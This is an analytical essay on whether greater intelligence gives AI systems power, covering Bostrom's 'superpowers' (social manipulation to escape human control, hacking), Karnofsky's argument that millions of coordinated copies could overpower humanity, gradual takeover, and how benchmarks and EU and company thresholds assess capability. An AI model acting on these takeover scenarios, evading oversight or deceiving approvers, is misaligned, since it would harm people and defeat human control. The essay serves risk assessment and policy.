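| Ability | How it could help the system |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategy | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
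| Hacking | Stealing money, hardware and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for everything else |

Bostrom calls these "superpowers" only if they substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A system that finds software flaws faster than any human expert does not have a superpower in this sense, because thousands of experts and other AI systems are also finding and fixing flaws. A system that did have one would be powerful almost by definition, so the argument depends on whether any system could get that far ahead. Bostrom suggests that one ability could produce the others. For example, a system exceptionally good at AI research might give itself the social skills it lacked. But to stay ahead, it would have to improve faster than any rival could copy it.

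The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review Grace quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence always brings a large gain in power. Before humans appeared, evolution had already produced much larger increases in brain size and complexity, with no comparable effect. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligent machine and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like that between an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant has a far bigger brain but does not rule over mice.

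Davis's objection is good evidence that power does not rise steadily with intelligence. It is little help in judging what happens above the human level, because only one species has made the jump to dominance, and we can't tell from a single case whether another jump is possible.

### Culture and cooperation

Humans became powerful late in their history. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and the industrial revolution about 250 years ago. Individual brains changed little in that time, but each generation inherited more tools, methods and institutions, and more people could work together. Some critics therefore attribute human dominance to culture and cooperation rather than brains.

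Readers debated whether greater intelligence brings greater power in the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*. One argued that if people became powerful by passing on culture, better ways of storing and communicating information may matter more than individual mental skill. Another wrote that people 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to a modern person with the internet. A third objected that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. This objection is strong because it shows that people had a large advantage over chimpanzees long before they had farms or writing.

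Brains and culture are hard to separate because each may have helped the other develop. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas's view that human brains began to grow when people started living in groups. Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* describes research by Steven Piantadosi and his colleagues that puts more weight on the brain. They attribute the difference between humans and other species to greater overall mental capacity, and show mathematically that small differences in memory can lead to large differences in ability.

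A simple model with invented numbers shows how a small change in the brain could have a large effect through culture. Suppose each generation invents two useful techniques and passes on a fixed share of what it knows. The stock of techniques grows until losses cancel out inventions, which happens at

2 / (1 − share passed on).

If each generation invents two techniques and passes on half of what it knows, the stock of techniques settles at 4. At 90% it settles at 20, and at 99% it settles at 200. Doubling the rate of invention only doubles these numbers. At 99%, a population starting with nothing needs about 69 generations, or roughly 1,700 years, to get halfway to its limit, and better transmission makes this take longer. So a slight improvement in memory or language could have led to most of human power, even though the results appeared much later. The delay is good evidence that people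 needed culture, but not that their brains were unimportant.

According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thinks human-level intelligence would be enough for a "wise singleton" to take over much of the accessible universe. A wise singleton is an actor that is patient, careful about catastrophic risks, perfectly coordinated and without opponents. By this reasoning, people are already intelligent enough to gain enormous power, and they mainly lack coordination.

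If individual brains explain human dominance, the main concern about AI is how much better a single system might reason than a person. If culture explains it, the main concern is how well many systems can store, copy and share what they learn. Developers can copy a model exactly and produce a new generation within months, so systems that reasoned no better than people could still accumulate knowledge much faster than people do.

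What one copy of an AI system learns while working for a customer reaches the other copies only if someone saves it in a shared record or trains the next model on it, and many customers keep their data private. Culture also includes institutions, such as markets and courts, which an AI system can't acquire just by learning about them. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* places AI models in a line of inventions, including printing and internet search, that help societies organise information. A printing press can make its owner powerful without having any power itself. This comparison fits a chatbot better than it fits an agent that can spend money and run other programs.

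### Capability and power

In their 2025 essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's site, Narayanan and Kapoor divide intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that AI's effects depend on power, and that ranking species on a single scale of intelligence is misleading because nobody has defined such a scale. In their view, human power comes from mastering tools rather than from biology, and AI is another tool that can increase it.

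Two copies of the same model can be equally capable but have very different power. If a bank uses one copy to draft letters and lets another make payments, only the second can empty an account.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. If two employees have to approve every large payment, a model that learns to reason better still needs their approval.

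An approval process protects a bank only if it can withstand the AI model's capabilities. A model good at hacking might bypass the approval software, and one good at manipulation might deceive the employees. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* describes intelligence as the ability to gain access that nobody meant to give. No amount of reasoning can deduce a long random password, but an intelligent attacker may find another way in. The essay also points out that power mostly grows from existing power, since it is much easier to get richer if you are already rich. A system far more intelligent than everyone else might make a sudden jump in power, but the main example, an AI that invents nanotechnology and uses it to seize the Earth's surface, is speculative.

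The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid AI progress, replied that the focus on power obscures more than it clarifies. It cites a partly humorous 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses common objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a person. A jumbo jet is obviously larger than a person, even though size is hard to define. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide, for example, is longer than a person but much thinner. Similarly, Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was more intelligent than Einstein.

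This is a good answer to the complaint that intelligence has no clear definition, but it does not address whether greater intelligence brings greater power. People still decide where a jumbo jet flies, even though it is far larger than any of them.

The group's stronger reply is that people will give AI systems power because the systems are useful. It expects the keenest users, rather than cautious ones such as hospitals, to set the pace of adoption, and considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. These figures do not distinguish between asking AI for advice and letting it act alone, which gives it much more power. But if people keep handing over decisions, the external limits will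 weaken without any system breaking them.

The two sides also disagree about how far AI could surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the limit at the best human performance so far. It compares setting the limit there to seeing that the fastest person runs at 25 miles per hour and concluding that nothing in the universe can go faster.

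Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they don't think biology fixes human ability, because better data, training and tools keep raising it. AI is one of those tools, so to exceed human ability, AI systems have to outperform people who use AI, not just people working without it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised more donations than professional canvassers. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, although it isn't clear that giving to charity is against a donor's interests.

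### Why physicists do not run the world

Human societies are another test of whether intelligence brings power. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) argues that the answer depends partly on how intelligence is defined. If it is the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, Patel argues, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it is the ability to work with abstract ideas, then the most intelligent people, such as physicists, are not the most powerful.

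Patel thinks that games such as Go give us the wrong intuitions, because they reward strategic reasoning and leave out almost everything else. In real life, power comes more from the authority and trust needed to get many people to cooperate. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Patel accepts that an AI system could seek power, but he doubts that training systems to be better at coding and similar work makes them much more powerful.

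If the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, this shows that other traits also matter, such as charisma, ambition and a willingness to take risks, but intelligence may still matter a lot. A commenter on Patel's blog makes this point effectively by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

Suppose, for illustration, that power depends equally on four unrelated factors: intelligence, charisma, ambition and luck. Each then has a correlation of 0.5 with power. In a population of a million, the most powerful person would be about 4.9 standard deviations above average in power, but typically only about 2.4 above average in intelligence. That is within the top 1%, but roughly 7,500 people would be more intelligent. The most powerful person would almost never be the most intelligent, even though intelligence matters as much as each of the other factors.

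This model adds the four traits together, so a very high level of one can make up for low levels of the others. If the traits are instead complements, a brilliant system that nobody trusts will stay weak. Evidence about people can't settle which is true of AI, because people's intelligence covers a fairly narrow range. An AI system may also combine traits that rarely occur together in one person. One reply to Patel suggests that, with the right training data, a system could understand theory as well as a great physicist and people as well as a politician.

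Patel also argues that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well it does. The national comparison is weak evidence about causes, since richer countries also have better schools and nutrition. Patel's historical example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but gained little power from his talent and died in poverty, even though Britain gained a great deal from having many people like him.

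Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary business, rather than a single AI to outthink the world. This could still leave people with little power. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* distinguishes a rapid takeover by exceptionally capable systems from a gradual one, in which AI systems accumulate more wealth and influence than people. If an automated firm started with a thousandth of its established rivals' resources and doubled them every year while theirs grew by 5%, it would catch up in about 11 years. Governments would have time to respond, if they noticed and agreed on what to do. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that people would lose power in the most radical ways only if AI systems became extremely powerful, and considers the case for expecting such powerful systems speculative.

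### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people, because there could be so many of them. He imagines a system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely. Developing such a system takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a developer that could afford the training could also afford to run a great many copies. The number of copies that could run for a year on the same amount of computation is

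operations used in training / (operations per second for one copy × seconds in a year).

Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for each copy, both within the range of estimates in an earlier report by Cotra. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of work. The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers, which might soon bring their number into the billions.

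Reasoning models make this estimate less certain, because they do better when they use more computation on each problem. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* explains that the extra computation could reduce the number of copies a developer can run at once and make the first human-level systems much more expensive. Lukas Finnveden points out in *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized* that if developers reach human-level AI with a smaller training run, the computers used for it can run fewer copies. However, a small run would use only a small share of the world's computers, so the developer could look for more elsewhere.

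The table applies Karnofsky's formula to smaller training runs and to copies that need a thousand times as much computation.

| Operations used in training | Copies at 10¹⁴ operations per second | Copies at 10¹⁷ operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 317 million | 317,000 |
| 10²⁸ | 3.2 million | 3,200 |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 |

A developer with 32 expert copies of an AI has the equivalent of a good research team, but it can't rival humanity. The number of copies might not stay that small. If the cost of running a copy fell sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for gains in algorithmic efficiency, the same budget would run a thousand times as many copies after about four years.

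The number of copies also overstates what they could achieve together. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* assumes that twice as many copies produce twice as much output. This is reasonable for separate tasks such as answering letters, but less so for research, much of which has to happen in sequence. If output grew only with the square root of the number of copies, 300 million copies would produce about 17,000 times as much as one. Someone would also have to organise the copies, and a manager who gained a million new analysts overnight would struggle to find useful work for most of them.

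Karnofsky compares the danger to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. They would be dangerous because there were so many of them and they acted together, even if none of them were more intelligent than an expert on Earth. In this essay he assumes, rather than argues, that AI systems would have such a goal and would coordinate, so that he can ask whether they could win.

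The assumption about coordination is probably the easiest to challenge. Many companies and governments will have AI systems, which might keep each other in check. Karnofsky answers that this offers no protection if the systems all have goals that conflict with ours and cooperate against us. That is true, but if only one company's copies turned against people, everyone else's systems could help stop them. Copies of one model may coordinate easily because they reason in similar ways. But they would also share weaknesses, so defenders who caught one copy could learn how to catch the rest.

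Karnofsky's argument about large numbers of AI copies still depends on reasoning, because each copy has to match a skilled remote worker, including at planning and at solving unfamiliar problems. Extra copies of a system that reasons less well than that add little power, and even three hundred million copies of a spelling checker would not be a threat. Once systems reach that level, having a hundred times as many copies could well add more power than further improving how each one reasons.

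## How to weigh reasoning in a risk assessment

If an AI system has to match a skilled remote worker before large numbers of copies become dangerous, an assessor needs to know how well a new system reasons. Researchers have built hard tests to measure this, but by late 2026 the best models scored near the maximum on several of them.

### What the current tests measure

Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of difficult mathematics problems with known answers. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro held the record in 2025 with 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, and GPT-6 Astra reached 98% in September 2026. Part of this rise came from corrections to the test. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch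 AI's corrections raised scores but barely changed the ranking of models.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had the solutions to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for testing, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 whose solutions Epoch AI had kept back, so this access does not seem to explain its score.

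Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions that experts wrote across many academic subjects, so it tests specialist knowledge as well as reasoning. The best model scored 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced the test in January 2025. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The test's makers have also issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 68% in October. GPT-6 Astra came last on Humanity's Last Exam in the tables OpenAI published for it, despite a nearly perfect FrontierMath score, so the two tests measure somewhat different things.

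The ARC-AGI tests, which Chollet started, require hardly any specialist knowledge. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task without training. In ARC-AGI-3, the test-taker plays short games without instructions and has to work out what the controls do and how to win. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on these games in spring 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. By November, the results page of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, listed GPT-6.2 at 100%.

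| Test | What it contains | Earlier score | Best score found for late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level problems with known answers | 13% (2025) | 98% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 8% (early 2025) | 74% |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 refined questions from the same exam | None | 68% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles | 24% (winner of the 2025 competition) | 96% |
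| ARC-AGI-3 | Games without instructions | 0.4% (spring 2026) | 81% or 100%, depending on the set-up |

### Why a saturated test stops informing

A test is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. As in the Epoch Capabilities Index, suppose a model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve, here

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)),

where a is the model's ability and d is the difficulty of the test. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of ability raises this to 73%. A model that is already 4 units above the difficulty scores 98.2%, and one more unit raises this only to 99.3%. On a test of 48 questions, that is a difference of about half a question, which nobody could tell from luck.

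A saturated test can still identify weaker models. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2 but under 3% on ARC-AGI-3, so an assessor can be fairly sure it lacks something the leading models have. The assessor needs a harder test to evaluate the leading models.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe one such test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. It has 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved as of August 2026, and a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. The same model scores 98% on another set of research-level problems, so neither figure is a general measure of how well it reasons.

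A fixed test budget can also make an AI agent look less capable than it is. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that longer tasks usually require more computation, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. A $300 test budget can't show what a well-funded user could achieve. OpenAI, for example, used 880,000 agent-hours on the Navier–Stokes problem.

High scores can also reflect recall. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, but only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The rebuilt version may simply be harder, but the gap is large enough that an assessor should not treat the 100% score as evidence of novel problem-solving.

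### Three ways to go beyond one score

#### A total across ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the range and level of mental skills of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, adapted tests that psychologists use on people, and scored each ability out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
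|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

On-the-spot reasoning, which is close to solving new problems, improved more than any other ability. Long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information, stayed at zero.

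The individual scores are more useful than the total. Because the total is a sum, a system with full marks in nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%, even though that one gap could stop it from doing many jobs. Equal weights also suit risk assessment poorly. Perfect reasoning would have raised GPT-5's total by 3 points, less than the 4 points it would have gained from perfect hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that their score directly predicts automation or economic effects, so GPT-5's 57% does not mean that it is more than halfway to transformative AI.

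#### A comparison with adults

The protocol that Burnell and colleagues proposed for Google DeepMind scores each of the ten faculties separately. Evaluators first give a system a range of private tests for each faculty. They give the same tests, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They then calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the results as a profile.

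A profile scores each faculty separately, so weak memory shows even when reasoning is strong. A system that scores below the median adult on even one faculty will probably struggle with some real tasks, whatever its other scores. But the profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and there are no good tests yet for several faculties, including learning and attention.

Percentiles are also less informative at the top, where many dangerous abilities lie. In a country with 50 million adults, 500,000 people are above the 99th percentile. A system at that level might be a competent problem-solver or better than any person alive, and the consequences could be very different. The protocol is therefore more useful for checking whether a system has ordinary human weaknesses than for measuring how far it exceeds human experts.

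#### Matching abilities to demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use a method called ADeLe to rate what each question demands on 18 dimensions, including logical reasoning, social understanding, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. The ratings run from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings largely agreed with those of five people on a sample.

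The researchers then measured 15 language models on the same scales. A model's ability on a dimension is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, when no other demand is higher. For example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should usually answer a level 3 science question correctly and fail one at level 5.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate a prediction with four abilities. The names of the abilities in this table are only examples.

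| | Attention | Logical reasoning | Quantitative reasoning | Social understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Task's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The model is predicted to fail because its logical reasoning is two levels too low for the task. Its strong quantitative reasoning doesn't help, since the task requires hardly any. Raising its logical reasoning from 2 to 4 would give it roughly an even chance of success. An assessor couldn't work out any of this from only the model's average score of 2.25 across the four abilities.

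A statistical program learns from a model's past results how the demands combine. One way to judge its accuracy is to pair questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong, and check how often the program gave the model a better chance on the one it answered correctly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. ADeLe was right 84% of the time for new questions from familiar tasks, 81% for unseen tasks and 75% for unseen benchmarks. On unseen tasks, a language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions was right 79% of the time.

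These are good results, but the accuracy on unseen benchmarks fell most for reasoning models, the ones an assessor is likely to worry about. The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, already answered 84% of the questions correctly, so the questions are probably too easy to be much use in assessing the models of late 2026. They are also text-only and rarely test the abilities an agent needs.

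ADeLe helps explain why people disagree about whether AI can reason. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes conflicting studies as partly right, because their tests required different levels of reasoning. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks are meant to measure with what their questions require. On the team's measure of how well the two matched, no benchmark scored above 40% and nine scored zero, including one called "Reasoning".

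The team criticises methods that look for a general factor, because these rely on differences between models and so can't detect an ability that every model lacks. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, so it can't explain any difference between them, although it may limit what both can do. The team is promoting its own method, but this criticism is correct whichever method one prefers.

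### What memory, learning, reliability and autonomy add

The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how much memory can matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. The same model scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that a similar change helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

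The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defends the standard set-up as the fairest way to compare models from different companies, which is a good reason to use it for rankings. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard set-up with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. But a risk assessor wants to know what a determined user could do with a system. Such a user would choose whichever software worked best, so the higher score is more relevant for assessing risk.

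Learning from experience is a related ability, and a model that can't store new memories can partly make up for this if someone gives it a place to keep notes. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an agent from an openly available model and ran it without internet access. While playing an ARC-AGI-3 game, the agent tested guesses about the rules and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs in files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training on the test games. An agent that keeps such files for months could gain skills after its safety tests, so the assessor would have to test it again.

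Reliability determines how long a task a system can finish without help. On a task where all 100 steps must succeed, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its attempts. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90%. METR measures the length of task, in hours of human work, that an AI agent can complete half the time. *My picture of the present in AI* notes that the older version of this test is mostly saturated at 50% reliability. A 50% success rate could still be enough for a criminal, who would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

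A system's autonomy depends on its abilities and on the people who deploy it, who decide whether it needs approval for each step, how long it runs and which accounts it can use. Assessing the model alone can't account for these decisions, so Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, and testing it again on the work it will do. They also recommend measuring propensities separately, as does *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026).

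### What the EU rules use

The EU's AI Act bases its strictest rules for AI models on general ability. A general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

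Because capabilities are hard to measure, the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, considering benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users, among other things.

Training compute is a practical threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a model can't lower it by deliberately doing badly on a test. But the relation between compute and ability changes as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms were becoming six times as efficient each year. If that rate has held since the Act came into force in August 2024, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10²⁵-operation model from August 2024 with about 1.5 × 10²³ operations.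 At a threefold rate, the developer would need about 8 × 10²³. Either way, a model with the abilities that worried legislators in 2024 could now fall far below the threshold.

The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which keep improving, but its threshold for presuming that a model has them stays at 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute. A mediocre new model can therefore exceed the threshold without having high-impact capabilities as the Act defines them.

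Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave further reason to doubt compute as a measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that better algorithms contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates of the number of operations were typically too high. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

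A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations can still exceed the EU threshold of 10²⁵, so Kaplan's figures do not establish that the EU rules miss these models. The figures are a bigger problem for laws with higher thresholds, such as California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Its threshold is 10²⁶, so on a plain reading it would not treat these models as frontier models. Kaplan works for a company that these rules affect, and outsiders can't check its figures, but errors in outsiders' own estimates are also a problem for a rule that depends on compute.

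### What the companies' thresholds use

The leading companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for specific harms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, so a high score in mathematics would not qualify it by itself.

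The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and AI research. It comes closest to a threshold for reasoning because it adds exploratory levels for "instrumental reasoning". But it defines the lower level by what the reasoning makes possible. A model reaches that level when it can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

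Companies still consider general ability when they apply their thresholds. According to the online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used a version of the index when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its safety policy. Such an index can show whether progress is speeding up, which is relevant to the threshold for AI research, but not whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

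### Weighing general and specific thresholds

Thresholds for specific abilities are closer to the harm, so a company can use them to choose safeguards. If a model can help a novice make a weapon, the company can block requests for that help and watch for attempts to get around the block. A high reasoning score doesn't point to any particular safeguard. Tests for specific abilities can also catch a specialised model such as ESM3, which a threshold for general ability could miss.

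The main limitation of tests for specific dangers is that someone has to think of the harm beforehand and design a good test for it. The companies' lists of dangers are short, and the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found in cryptography are one danger that a standard hacking test might have missed. A large rise in general ability is therefore a reason to look for new dangers, even when every existing test is reassuring.

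A threshold for general ability could help evaluators choose which models to test thoroughly for dangerous capabilities. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, and ten have a dangerous capability. Testing all 100 thoroughly would be expensive. The threshold might select 25 models, including nine of the ten dangerous ones. Evaluators would then do a quarter of the testing and miss only one dangerous model, perhaps a specialised biology tool. A separate rule for models trained on biological data could catch that one too.

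General ability should determine how thoroughly evaluators examine a model, while specific tests and the conditions of deployment should determine which safeguards it needs. The EU already uses general ability in roughly this way, since its compute threshold determines which developers have to look for specific risks. This is reasonable as long as the threshold identifies highly capable models, but compute is becoming a worse way to do that. Regulators would do better to combine it with results from tests on which the best models don't yet score near the maximum, and to update both often.

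### Limiting intelligence to what a job needs

Giving a system no more intelligence than its job requires would reduce the danger more directly. A program that sorts a hospital's letters does not need the ability to find flaws in the hospital's software. Without that ability, the program cannot find flaws to exploit in pursuit of a faulty goal, and an attacker cannot use it to find them.

An organisation could use ADeLe's scales to rate the demands of a job and pick the weakest model that meets them. But a model whose ability equals the demand succeeds only half the time. On the S-shaped curve used earlier, with levels as units, a model's ability would need to be about 3 levels above the demand for it to succeed 95% of the time, and about 4.6 levels above for 99%. The real curves may be steeper, which would reduce these margins. Still, a job that needs high reliability may require a model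 much more capable than the job's difficulty suggests, and that extra ability is available for other purposes.

Limiting a model's intelligence can create risks of its own. A model that reasons poorly may misunderstand an unusual instruction or fall for a simple trick. Companies also have a financial reason to use one general model instead of choosing and maintaining a different one for each job.

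The proposal is most practical where a specialised model already does the job well, as with hurricane forecasts. It offers little protection in scientific research or the defence of computer networks, where the job requires strong general reasoning. In those fields, people have to limit what the system can access and what it can do without approval.
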